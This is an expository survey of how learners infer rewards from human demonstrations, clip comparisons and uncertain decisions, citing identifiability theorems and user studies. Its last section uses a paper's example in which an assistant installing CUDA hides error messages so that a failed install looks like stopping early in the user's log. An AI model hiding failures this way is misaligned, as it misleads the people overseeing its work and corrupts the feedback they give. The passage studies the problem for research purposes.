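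In MDPs with more states, Cao and colleagues require that an equation like the one in the proof, w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = z(s) − δE[z(s′)], can hold for every state and action only if w or z is constant. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so this condition should be met if the actions differ enough in their effects. The data are harder to obtain because an experimenter can't set a person's discount factor, but the experimenter could use a task that might end after any step. Someone who wants the highest expected total reward and doesn't otherwise discount should treat a 50% chance of continuing like a discount factor of 0.5.

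### Deadlines and loops

A deadline can replace the second discount factor. With one decision left, the user chooses by immediate reward alone, as if the discount factor were zero. With two left, the user also weighs how the first choice affects the reward from the second. If the reward function stays the same over time, a learner can compare the user's behaviour at different distances from the deadline, although it needs to see many runs.

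Kim et al. and Cao et al. studied this case for entropy-regularised users, with deterministic transitions and a reward that depends on state and action. Kim et al. also assume that the user always starts in the same state and can get from any state and action to any other. Under these assumptions, some deadline is long enough for the user's behaviour to determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the loops in the MDP have no common factor greater than one.

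Cao and colleagues give a version with an explicit deadline. If the user can reach every state within d steps of the start, and two loops through the start have lengths R and R′ with no common factor, then d + RR′ decisions are enough. If the user can stay put in the starting state, d + 1 decisions are enough. Their version also allows a reward for the final state, provided that the learner knows it. It extends to uncertain transitions if the user's actions in each state have as many linearly independent sets of transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

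One of their examples shows the role of loop lengths. From A the user can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. There is a loop of length two (A, B, A) and one of length three (A, C, B, A). Every state can be reached from A in at most one step, so 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 decisions are enough.

If C led to A instead of B, every loop would have length two and the MDP would fail the test. It would fail because, ignoring discounting, we could add 1 to every reward the user gets in A and subtract 1 from every reward in B and C without changing the user's behaviour. The user is in A at every other step, so the changes cancel in pairs, and all paths with the same start and the same number of steps change by the same total.

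This trick doesn't work in the original MDP. Three trips round the short loop take six steps, the same as two trips round the long one. The change leaves the total reward for the three short trips the same but lowers the total for the two long trips by 2, because each long trip spends one step in A and two in other states. A user with the altered reward would therefore take the long loop less often, and the learner would detect the difference.

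With deterministic transitions, the probability of a path (from a fixed start and with no final reward) is proportional to the exponential of its total reward divided by λ. Path frequencies therefore give the differences between path totals. The loops matter for the next step, which is to split these totals into rewards for single steps. Kim and colleagues warn that researchers often apply a similar formula to MDPs with uncertain transitions, where it can be wrong. In their completely random MDP, the formula predicts that the user will reach the valuable state more often than they would by chance.

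Without a deadline, one policy can't determine a reward that depends on both state and action, as the three explanations of the 80% habit showed, but it can sometimes determine a reward that depends only on the state. Two states are linked if the user can go to either of them from the same state, which may be one of the two. States joined by a chain of links also count as linked. Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. The table compares the tests on three small MDPs.

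| Horizon | Reward depends on | Test | Home and office | C leads to B | C leads to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | State and action | Loop lengths have no common factor | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Infinite | State only | All states are linked | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The middle MDP fails the second test because B always leads to A and no other state does. The learner therefore can't distinguish a user who likes being in B from one who likes being in A one step later.

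Most real settings should pass the loop test, since one state where the user can stay put is enough. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze should make sure the mouse can stand still.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues catalogue what various kinds of data cannot determine about the reward in MDPs with no deadline. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a drive to work is quick half the time and slow half the time. A user who values a quick drive at 4 and a slow one at −2 gets an average of 1, the same as a user who values both at 1. The two users behave identically, because only the average over next states affects the choice to drive. Skalse and colleagues call a change to the reward that preserves this average a redistribution.

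Their catalogue covers two kinds of logit-like user, the entropy-regularised user and one they call Boltzmann-rational. The Boltzmann-rational user makes logit errors at each step but values the future as if they would make no more errors. The two users can behave differently, but their behaviour leaves exactly the same features of the reward undetermined. The table gives the main entries for behaviour and for the numerical scores one might obtain from it. The last two columns show whether the data are enough to find the best policy in the same MDP and to rank all policies correctly.

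| Unlimited data on | Changes that the data can't detect | Best policy? | Full ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value q of every action | Redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| A logit-like user's policy | Redistribution and potential shaping | Yes | Yes |
| The total reward of every complete path | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and any change to steps the user can't reach | Yes | Yes |
| A perfect user's policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | No, except in special cases |

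If the learner sees paths instead of the whole policy, it also gets no direct evidence about states the user never visits. A logit-like user eventually tries every action, so these are only the unreachable states. A perfect user may avoid large parts of the MDP, and the reward there can then vary widely as long as it stays too low to make a visit worthwhile.

All the entries in the table are good enough for computing the best policy in the MDP where the learner collected the data, so the ambiguity does no harm there. But perfect behaviour is not enough if the program that uses the reward can find only a good policy rather than the best one. The user's behaviour shows that the rejected actions are worse but not how much worse, so the program might treat a disastrous action as almost as good as the best one.

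Even logit-like behaviour may not reveal enough about the reward to make predictions in a new MDP. Suppose a new road makes 90% of drives quick. The user who values quick and slow drives at 4 and −2 now gets an average of 3.4, while the other still gets 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transitions change, the inferred reward's new average can be any number. The theorem requires a reward that can vary with the next state. A reward that depends only on state and action rules out redistribution but not potential shaping, which was enough to make the predictions differ for the home-and-office user when half the trips failed.

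Combining two kinds of data always helps if each reveals changes to the reward that the other doesn't. But within a single MDP, most of the sources in the catalogue miss similar changes. Skalse and colleagues conclude that using behaviour from several MDPs is a more promising way to reduce the ambiguity, which is consistent with Cao and colleagues' result for two discount factors.

### Wrong assumptions and unlimited data

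All these theorems assume that the learner has the right model of the user. Skalse and Abate (2024) ask which mistakes in the model still let a learner with unlimited data infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly. For both kinds of logit-like user, the only such mistake is a wrong value for the size of the errors (β or λ). As with the flights, this changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

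The requirement is less strict if the learner only needs to find the best policy. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational user will still find that policy if the real user sometimes tries every action and takes the best one more often than any other. Someone who usually picks the best action but makes mistakes at a fixed rate meets this condition, although the learner may rank the other policies wrongly. If the learner instead assumes a perfect user, any deviation from that assumption can lead it to the wrong policy.

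Mistakes about the discount factor or the transitions are much more dangerous. Suppose the home-and-office user has a discount factor of 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.8. One reward that fits the 80% habit under the learner's assumption gives the user an extra 17.4 immediately for choosing the office, then takes away 20 once they are there. At 0.8, the delayed loss counts as 16, so the office is better by 1.4. At the true discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts as 18, so home is better by 0.6 and the inferred reward implies that the user should do the opposite of what they usually do.

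A smaller mistake can have the same effect, for example if the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89 and the reward has an immediate gain of 179.4 and a later loss of 200. Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for exact opposites. They prove that the error can be 0.5 or more however small the mistake in the discount factor or the transitions.

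These are worst cases. In the example, the smaller the error in the discount factor, the more extreme the reward has to be to cause trouble. A learner with a prior that favours moderate rewards would be unlikely to choose a gain of 179.4 followed by a loss of 200 when a gain of 1.4 fits just as well. The theorems show that good data alone can't protect the learner from a slightly wrong discount factor, but they don't show that a typical learner will go badly wrong.

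The same caution applies to a related result by Skalse and Abate. They prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on users who are almost indifferent between options. If someone chooses the office 50.1% of the time and the learner records 49.9%, the learner gets the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such users may be rare, and an assistant that misjudged such a user would do them little harm.

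### People who change their minds

A learner can't infer the correct discount factor if the user doesn't discount exponentially. Psychologists have found that a hyperbola fits people's discounting better, with a reward t steps away weighted by 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan to buy and then exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the user buys the membership. Once they have bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise.

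No user who discounts exponentially and has this reward would plan to buy a membership and then go home, since that only loses money. A learner that assumes exponential discounting must treat the behaviour as a mistake or infer that the user enjoys buying memberships. But knowing the right discounting rule doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate show that behaviour under any non-exponential rule generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the optimal policy, even in the same MDP. It isn't obvious what "optimal" should mean here, because the user wants different things at the counter and in the changing room. For users like this, the learner would need other evidence, such as their answers to direct questions.

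### How many demonstrations it takes

Real data is limited, and recent work has begun to measure how quickly estimates approach what unlimited data would give. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study entropy-regularised users with a deadline and a reward that is linear in known features. Their learner chooses the weights for which the user's recorded behaviour comes closest to the best possible policy in total reward, including the entropy bonus. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, so four times as many runs halve the error. When the model is right and transitions are deterministic, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

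In the error measure, the importance of each direction in the space of weights depends on how strongly behaviour responds to changes in that direction. Changes that don't affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, add nothing to the error. The bound therefore describes how fast the learner finds the part of the reward that behaviour can determine, and more runs don't help it find the rest.

The bound also holds if the user isn't entropy-regularised or the features are wrong. The learner then approaches the weights that best fit the behaviour, which may not be the user's own.

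## Comparing stretches of behaviour

Demonstrating a task takes skill that many users don't have. Someone who can't steer a simulated robot can still watch two short clips of it moving and say which is better, and a learner can infer a reward from many such answers. Each clip shows a trajectory (the sequence of states the robot passes through and the actions it takes) or, more often, a short stretch of one. Most researchers assume that the user adds up the rewards in each clip and compares the totals, perhaps with occasional mistakes or logit noise.

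### Gambles and toll roads

In the introduction's gamble, a program chose between a safe result worth 0 and equal chances of a loss worth −10 and a win. A user who never errs ranks the three outcomes the same way whether the win is worth 5 or 20. But the gamble is worth −2.5 on average if the win is worth 5, and 5 on average if the win is worth 20, so the program should take it only in the second case.

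Logit answers can separate the two cases. With β = 0.1, the user prefers the win to the safe result 62% of the time if winning is worth 5 and 88% of the time if it is worth 20, so twenty answers are enough to tell the cases apart more than nine times in ten. A more careful user's answers are less informative. With β = 1, the user would pick the win more than 99% of the time in either case, and the learner would need hundreds of answers to distinguish them.

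If the program can gamble repeatedly, longer clips solve the problem without any errors. One clip could show a win followed by a loss, and the other could show two safe rounds. The user prefers the first clip only if winning is worth more than 10. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) makes the general point that the mix of outcomes within a long clip can replace the odds in a gamble.

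In a deterministic environment, error-free comparisons of whole trajectories are enough to identify the best plan. Each plan leads to exactly one trajectory from a given start, so the learner can find the trajectory the user prefers to all others from that start and copy it, without knowing how much better it is.

Comparing short clips can fail to identify the best plan even when every outcome is certain, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In a simplified version of their example, a van can reach its destination by a toll road, which takes one step and costs 10, or by two ordinary steps. The ordinary route is better if each ordinary step costs 4, but the toll road is better if each costs 6. A user who compares single steps prefers an ordinary step to the toll road in both cases. Two-step clips would show which route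 is better here, but for any fixed clip length, the same problem arises with a long enough ordinary route.

Logit noise doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each ordinary step costs 4, and we add 3 to the cost of every step. The toll road now costs 13 and each ordinary step costs 7. The difference is still 6, so a logit user who compares single steps gives the same answers as before. But the two-step ordinary route now costs 14, which makes the toll road the better choice.

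Comparing clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to every step's reward, because the constant changes both totals equally. This is harmless if every course of behaviour lasts equally long, but many tasks end when the program reaches a goal. If a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal, adding 2 per step makes it gain 1 per step instead, so its best plan is never to reach the goal.

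Knox and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The learner treats a finished task as a series of further steps with zero reward, and the user sees some clips in which the task ends early. In the van example, the user could then compare two ordinary steps with the toll road followed by nothing. The researchers point out that this assumes the user thinks time after the task is worth nothing, which may be wrong if the van could be earning money elsewhere.

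### Three ways to judge a clip

People may prefer one clip to another even when the rewards shown in it add up to less. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car scrapes a wall while escaping from a crash. Only the second clip contains any damage, so its total is lower, but most people would probably prefer it.

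Researchers have therefore proposed models in which the user also considers what the clip doesn't show. In the table, v\*(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s onwards, and q\*(s,a) is the highest expected total after first taking action a in state s. V(s) is the user's own estimate of the reward to come, which may be wrong, and s_T is the last state in the clip. Future rewards count in full.

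| Model | Score of a clip | What the user considers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s,a) | Only the rewards shown |
| Regret | −Σ [v\*(s) − q\*(s,a)] | How far each action falls short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T) | The rewards shown and what they expect next |

Each model can be combined with logit noise, with the difference in scores taking the place of the difference in reward. When outcomes are certain, the regret of a clip simplifies to

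v\*(s₀) − Σ r(s,a) − v\*(s_T),

which is the best total available at the start, minus the rewards shown and the best total still available at the end.

Suppose a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches its charger. A user who knows the way watches three two-step clips.

| Clip | Steps to charger at start | Steps to charger at end | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
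| A | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 | −7 |
| C | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0 | −10 |

A user who compares partial returns has no preference among these clips, although the robot in B is going the wrong way. Under the other two models, the user prefers A to B. Between B and C, a user who compares regret prefers C, because the robot makes no mistakes in it, while a user who compares bootstrapped returns prefers B, because the robot ends up closer to the charger. These two models predict the same preference if both clips start in the same state, outcomes are certain, and the user's expectations are right.

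The choice of preference model matters most for tasks with many steps. The differences between preference models largely disappear when people compare a language model's answers one response at a time, as they usually do.

### Users who already know the best behaviour

Knox and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of regret are enough to find the best behaviour in any MDP, including those with random outcomes. A clip's regret is zero if every action in it is optimal, and positive otherwise. If the user compares all pairs of clips of a given length, the clips they never rank below another are those with only optimal actions, and together these clips contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward that reproduces all the user's answers gives the same top-ranked clips, and therefore the same optimal actions.

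The proof works for clips of any length. It also allows for errors, as long as the user picks the clip with less regret more than half the time and picks each clip equally often when the regrets are equal. It doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the user's exact reward, because some changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, leave every regret unchanged.

In the gamble, one answer is now enough to tell whether winning is worth 20 or 5. If it is worth 20, gambling is the right decision, so both gambling clips have zero regret, whether the program wins or loses, and the safe clip has a regret of 5. If it is worth 5, the safe clip has zero regret and both gambling clips have a regret of 2.5.

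This requires an unusual way of judging, though. When winning is worth 20, the user has to prefer a clip in which the program loses 10 to one in which it loses nothing. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and interface design affect which one they judge.

The theorem reaches such a strong conclusion from error-free answers because it assumes the user has already solved the task. To compare regrets, the user has to know the best action in every state shown. This is plausible for a delivery van on a small map, but much less so for a chess position the user doesn't understand. Marklund and Van Roy object that people build AI systems partly to make good decisions where humans can't.

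### Separating goals from beliefs

A user can also be wrong about how the environment works. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid with a wall at its left edge. The user believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers clips in which it goes left. A learner whose model includes the wall, and which assumes that the user knows about it, can explain these preferences only by inferring that the left edge is valuable in itself.

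A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can also explain this by assigning a high V to the left edge and leaving the reward there low. It can tell the two explanations apart using pairs of clips that end in the same state. The user expects the same future reward after both clips, so any preference comes from the rewards shown.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, the user's preferences between complete futures must come from a reward function. Second, the user must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The imagined future can be wrong, but its long-run pattern must not depend on where it starts. Some combination of r and V then reproduces the user's preferences, and in any such combination r ranks complete futures as the user does. Error-free answers are enough if the user compares clips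 of every length. The reward r can differ from the true one by a constant per step, but this doesn't matter here because the theorem is about tasks that never end.

The researchers tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with a reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. They simulated two users with this reward, one who knew about the walls and one who thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. Both made logit choices between three-step clips of random movement. The learner estimated a reward and a V for each square, and recovered the same reward from both users.

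Reducing the typical error to 0.1 took about 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for 25 squares. The researchers had left out pairs that ended in the same state to make the test harder. Learning was even slower when they multiplied the users' expectations by 2, 4 or 8, which gave the expectations more influence on the answers than the rewards had. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state.

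The analysis also covers learners that assume the wrong model. The next table shows whether each learner would infer a reward that reflects the user's goals if it had unlimited comparisons and knew how the environment works.

| How the user judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
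| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model succeeds wherever either of the others does. It covers users who judge by partial return because they are the special case in which V is zero everywhere. For users who judge by regret, the learner can treat each action's shortfall from the best one as a reward. Maximising that reward leads to the same best behaviour, provided the user's beliefs are correct. These results assume unlimited data, so they don't reflect the added difficulty of estimating V as well as r.

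### A delivery van and fifty people

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues gave participants a known reward and asked them to compare clips of a delivery van driving on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on an ordinary road or $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

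Of the 143 people who took part, the researchers excluded 58 for poor answers to a comprehension test and 35 more for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The other 50 made 1,812 usable comparisons.

The researchers scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual answers. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57, equivalent to giving every actual answer a probability of 54% and 56% respectively. The gap looks small, and both models are far from predicting people's answers well. However, the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the scores would probably differ for ordinary clips.

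A more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the rewards shown and the value of the final state, scored 0.55. With the weight on the rewards shown set to 1, the final state had a weight of 0.94 and the starting state −0.53. Those two weights would be 1 and −1 under regret, and 1 and 0 under bootstrapped return with accurate expectations, so these participants were about halfway between the two. They cared about where the van ended up and gave it partial credit for starting in a bad position.

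Allowing for a fixed rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of these models' predictions, possibly because the researchers had already excluded the least attentive participants.

They then learned rewards from the answers and tested the best behaviour under each reward. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but with 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Partial return led to near-optimal driving only after a second batch of answers was added. With the first batch alone, it always led to worse driving than moving at random. The two clips in each pair had the same number of moves, so the answers couldn't show whether an extra move was good or bad. The researchers added the second batch, which included clips that ended early, to fix this.

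They also ran simulations on 100 random maps. One simulated user compared regrets, another compared partial returns, and each learner had the correct model of its user. The table shows the number of maps on which the learned reward led to near-optimal driving.

| Comparisons | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 51 | 66 | 83 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 96 |
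| Partial return | 41 | 52 | 73 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 91 |

Neither learner had a mistaken model here, so the gap reflects how informative the answers were. The regret users had an advantage because the program that generated their answers already had the best route from every square. In another test with error-free answers, longer clips greatly improved learning from partial returns, and with 20-step clips it did about as well as learning from regret. This is consistent with the theory, since longer clips come closer to whole trajectories.

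The researchers also tested the gamble, using maps on which some squares gave a win or a loss with equal probability. The regret learner was near-optimal on every map. Learning from error-free partial returns failed on every map where a win was worth 1,000 and a loss −50, and on every map where a win was worth 100 and a loss −1,000. Logit noise fixed the second case but not the first. With stakes this high and β = 1, a logit user almost never makes a mistake about the gamble, so the noise adds little information. This helps explain why noise didn't fix the first case, but less so why it fixed the second.

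### The imperfect teachers of B-Pref

Small maps allow exact calculations, but most research on comparisons uses simulated robots and neural networks. Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref tests for this kind of research, around a simulated teacher that compares clips by partial return. The teacher has three settings besides the logit noise and slips mentioned in the introduction.

A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one after it, so in a 50-step clip the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight. Another teacher skips a pair if both clips earn too little reward, for example less than a tenth of what the robot currently averages over the same length of time. A third declares a tie if the two clips' total rewards are close. Both thresholds rise as the robot improves.

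The researchers tested one fault at a time on four tasks. In two, a simulated body had to learn to walk, and in the others a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. They used two learning programs, PEBBLE and a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, with budgets of hundreds to thousands of answers. Both programs assumed partial return with logit noise.

Wrong answers often did serious damage, whether they came from slips or from logit noise, even though the learners' model of the teacher with logit noise was essentially correct. This is compatible with the introduction's finding that a noisy user can reveal more than a perfect one, because that finding applies to unlimited data. A learner with a limited budget can't measure error rates precisely, and in a simulated robot's largely predictable world, the ranking alone already reveals most of what the learner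 needs.

Skips and ties did no such damage. On the hardest walking task, with a four-legged robot, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties were both more useful than a perfect teacher who always picked a winner. Ties probably helped because they show that two clips are close, while a forced choice between them counts as much as a choice between a good clip and a terrible one. A tie therefore provides some of the information about size that error-free answers lack, without the harm that errors do. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about short-sightedness.

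Training PEBBLE as if each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong was meant to protect it from wrong answers, but made little difference on the only task reported, a two-legged walker with a teacher who was wrong 10% of the time. Choosing better questions helped more, at least with the four-legged robot. PEBBLE learned most when it asked about the pairs whose outcome it was least sure of, even though more of these were ties. Choosing pairs to cover varied behaviour was no better than choosing at random.

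### Changing how people answer

If people don't judge clips as the learner assumes, researchers can change the learner or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tried the second approach with the delivery van. They tried to change only how participants compared clips, while the participants' goal was still to earn as much money as possible.

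In the first experiment, the interface displayed each clip's partial return or regret. About 40 people saw each version, and 42 others saw neither figure. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating these figures requires already knowing the reward. In the second experiment, the researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret, and compared them with ten who were taught neither. They then repeated this with new participants who trained on the van but judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards.

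The last method changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". Each group had nine people.

| Method | Target model | Did answers fit it better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
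|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the figure | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training on another task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training on another task | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

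Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the learner's model but led to worse driving. The researchers attribute the worse driving to the model's failure to identify some rewards, which better-fitting answers can't fix. An interface that makes people more predictable is therefore useful only if the model they follow is informative.

Training in regret didn't carry over to the spaceship environment. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return, and the researchers suspect that the calculations tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

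The results for learned rewards are weaker evidence than those for answers. The researchers judged the rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test, and the spaceship rewards improved even where training hadn't changed the answers. The significance tests for the answers also have a weakness, because they treat each comparison as an independent observation even though a group's comparisons came from only nine or ten people in most experiments.

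A final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The question about decision-making didn't significantly move people towards regret. Another question asked which path they would "prefer to start with", to make them consider the rewards shown and the van's prospects afterwards. It significantly moved them towards regret, though it wasn't designed to. Wording can evidently affect how people judge gambles, but the researchers couldn't yet predict how.

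They suggest that a learner could benefit from both kinds of answer. Someone who judges outcomes can tell it that winning a lottery is better than losing, and someone who judges decisions can tell it not to buy a ticket.

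## When the user cannot see the whole situation

The users in earlier sections could see what they were choosing between. A traveller could read the price of each flight, and a person comparing clips could watch every step. Some of Marklund and Van Roy's simulated users were wrong about where a robot would go next, but they saw what it had already done. People make many real choices with less information. A doctor may have to treat a patient before anyone knows what is wrong, and someone who asks an AI assistant to install software may see only a log of messages. The doctor's uncertainty makes their preferences easier to infer, but the software user's limited view can make that impossible.

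### Decisions about uncertain cases

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a user who makes yes-or-no decisions when the right answer is uncertain. Their main example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The learner uses the patients' records and the doctor's decisions to try to infer how the doctor weighs treating someone who isn't having a heart attack against failing to treat someone who is. This problem, called inverse decision theory, comes from earlier work on medical tests, and Laidlaw and Russell were the first to analyze it statistically.

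The patient is either having a heart attack or not, and the doctor either treats or doesn't, so there are four outcomes, each with its own loss. Only two differences between these losses affect the decision: how much worse it is to treat a healthy patient than to leave them alone, and how much worse it is to leave a heart attack untreated than to treat it. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the decision, so the learner can rescale them to add up to 1. An unnecessary treatment then has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. If missing a heart attack is nine times as bad, c is 0.1.

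Let q be the probability that a patient with a given record is having a heart attack. Treating that patient is a mistake only if they are healthy, so its expected cost is c(1 − q). Not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Treating is therefore at least as good if

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q.

Adding cq to both sides gives c ≤ q. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats every patient whose probability q is at least c, so finding the doctor's threshold is the same as finding their trade-off.

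If the record always makes the diagnosis certain, q is either 0 or 1. Every doctor with c between 0 and 1 then treats all the patients with heart attacks and nobody else. No number of decisions can distinguish a doctor with c = 0.01, who would treat on the slightest suspicion, from one with c = 0.99. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, however they weigh public health against freedom of movement, but people might well disagree about a traveller who has symptoms and no test result.

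When cases are uncertain, every decision puts a bound on c. A doctor who treats a patient at 15% and sends one home at 6% has a threshold between the two. If the learner sees 100 patients whose probabilities are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the gap between the highest untreated probability and the lowest treated one is about 0.02 on average. The middle of that gap is typically within 0.005 of the true threshold. One suggestion in the introduction was to ask a user about gambles at different odds to find out how much a win is worth. Here, the patients already have different odds, so the learner only has to observe the doctor's decisions.

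The general result depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. Let p_c be the density of q around c, which is 1 in the uniform example. Any threshold that fits all the decisions is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions is at least

m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

Keeping the error to at most 0.02 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 185 decisions in the uniform case, and ten times as many if most patients are clear-cut cases and the density near the threshold is only 0.1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

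Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, whereas it took four times as many recorded runs for the entropy-regularised users in the section on Markov decision processes. This is because the doctor never errs at random, so each decision gives a firm bound instead of a noisy measurement that the learner has to average with others.

### Doctors who ignore part of the evidence

A busy doctor may not use everything in the record. Laidlaw and Russell model this by assuming that the user picks the best decision rule from a limited set, such as the rules that depend only on blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows the set, it can replace q with the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements alone, and the same formula applies. The theorem requires that raising c never changes a decision from not treating to treating. Rules based on a fixed selection of measurements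 meet this condition.

Two invented patients show why the replacement matters.

| Patient | Probability from the full record | Probability from blood pressure and heart rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 20% | Treated |
| B | 40% | 5% | Sent home |

If the doctor had used the full record, treating A would mean that the threshold c is at most 0.03 and sending B home would mean that it is above 0.40, so no threshold fits both decisions. If the doctor looked only at the two measurements, any threshold above 0.05 and up to 0.20 fits. The contradiction in the first case can show that the learner's assumption about what the doctor looked at is wrong.

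The problem is harder if the learner doesn't know which evidence the doctor used and has to infer that along with c. Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee then requires a number of decisions that grows with 1/ε², so halving the error can take four times as many decisions. The number also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be following. If the doctor relies on only a few of the recorded measurements, and some further conditions hold, the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of recorded measurements.

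This guarantee also needs a smoothness condition. Roughly, any other way of using the evidence that can almost reproduce the doctor's decisions must also be able to almost reproduce those of a doctor with a slightly different c. Laidlaw and Russell give a case where the condition fails and c can't be identified. They also show that some problems need a number of decisions proportional to 1/ε², but the exact requirement is still an open question.

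Knowing that the doctor is close to optimal isn't enough to determine c. Suppose the probabilities are uniform and the doctor treats everyone above 10%. The doctor may have c = 0.1 and be making no mistakes, or may have c = 0.2 and be treating too many people, with an average cost only 6% above the minimum. Mistakes near the threshold add little to the average cost, but the choices that reveal c are the ones near the threshold. An assumption about which measurements the doctor ignores is more useful than a limit on the total cost of mistakes, because it predicts which mistakes the doctor will make.

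Laidlaw and Russell also suggest estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance, to test whether a doctor applies the same standard to both. But if a rushed doctor reads less of the uninsured patients' records, a learner that assumes equal attention could wrongly attribute the resulting difference in decisions to the doctor's values.

### Rating an installation from its log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* deals with the software user. If a logit user sees everything and the learner knows β, the learner can infer the total reward of each course of events up to a constant (see the introduction).

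Now suppose that the user sees only an observation o, such as a log, and has to guess what happened. Let B(s | o) be the probability the user gives to the course of events s after seeing o, and let G(s) be its total reward. The user's rating of the observation is the average

Ḡ(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), where the sum runs over every possible course of events s.

The user then makes logit choices between observations, using the average Ḡ in place of the true total G. A learner that assumes the user saw everything will treat these averages as the true totals.

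In the paper's main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a set of tools for programming graphics chips. It can install CUDA normally, in which case a failure leaves an error message in the log, or it can use a command that hides error messages. If the log mentions only the driver, either the assistant stopped after installing it, or CUDA failed and the assistant hid the error. Suppose the user considers these two explanations equally likely. The totals below use one of the paper's settings for the rewards.

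| What happened | What the log shows | True total | Total inferred by a learner that assumes full sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | Driver | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Driver and error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | Driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

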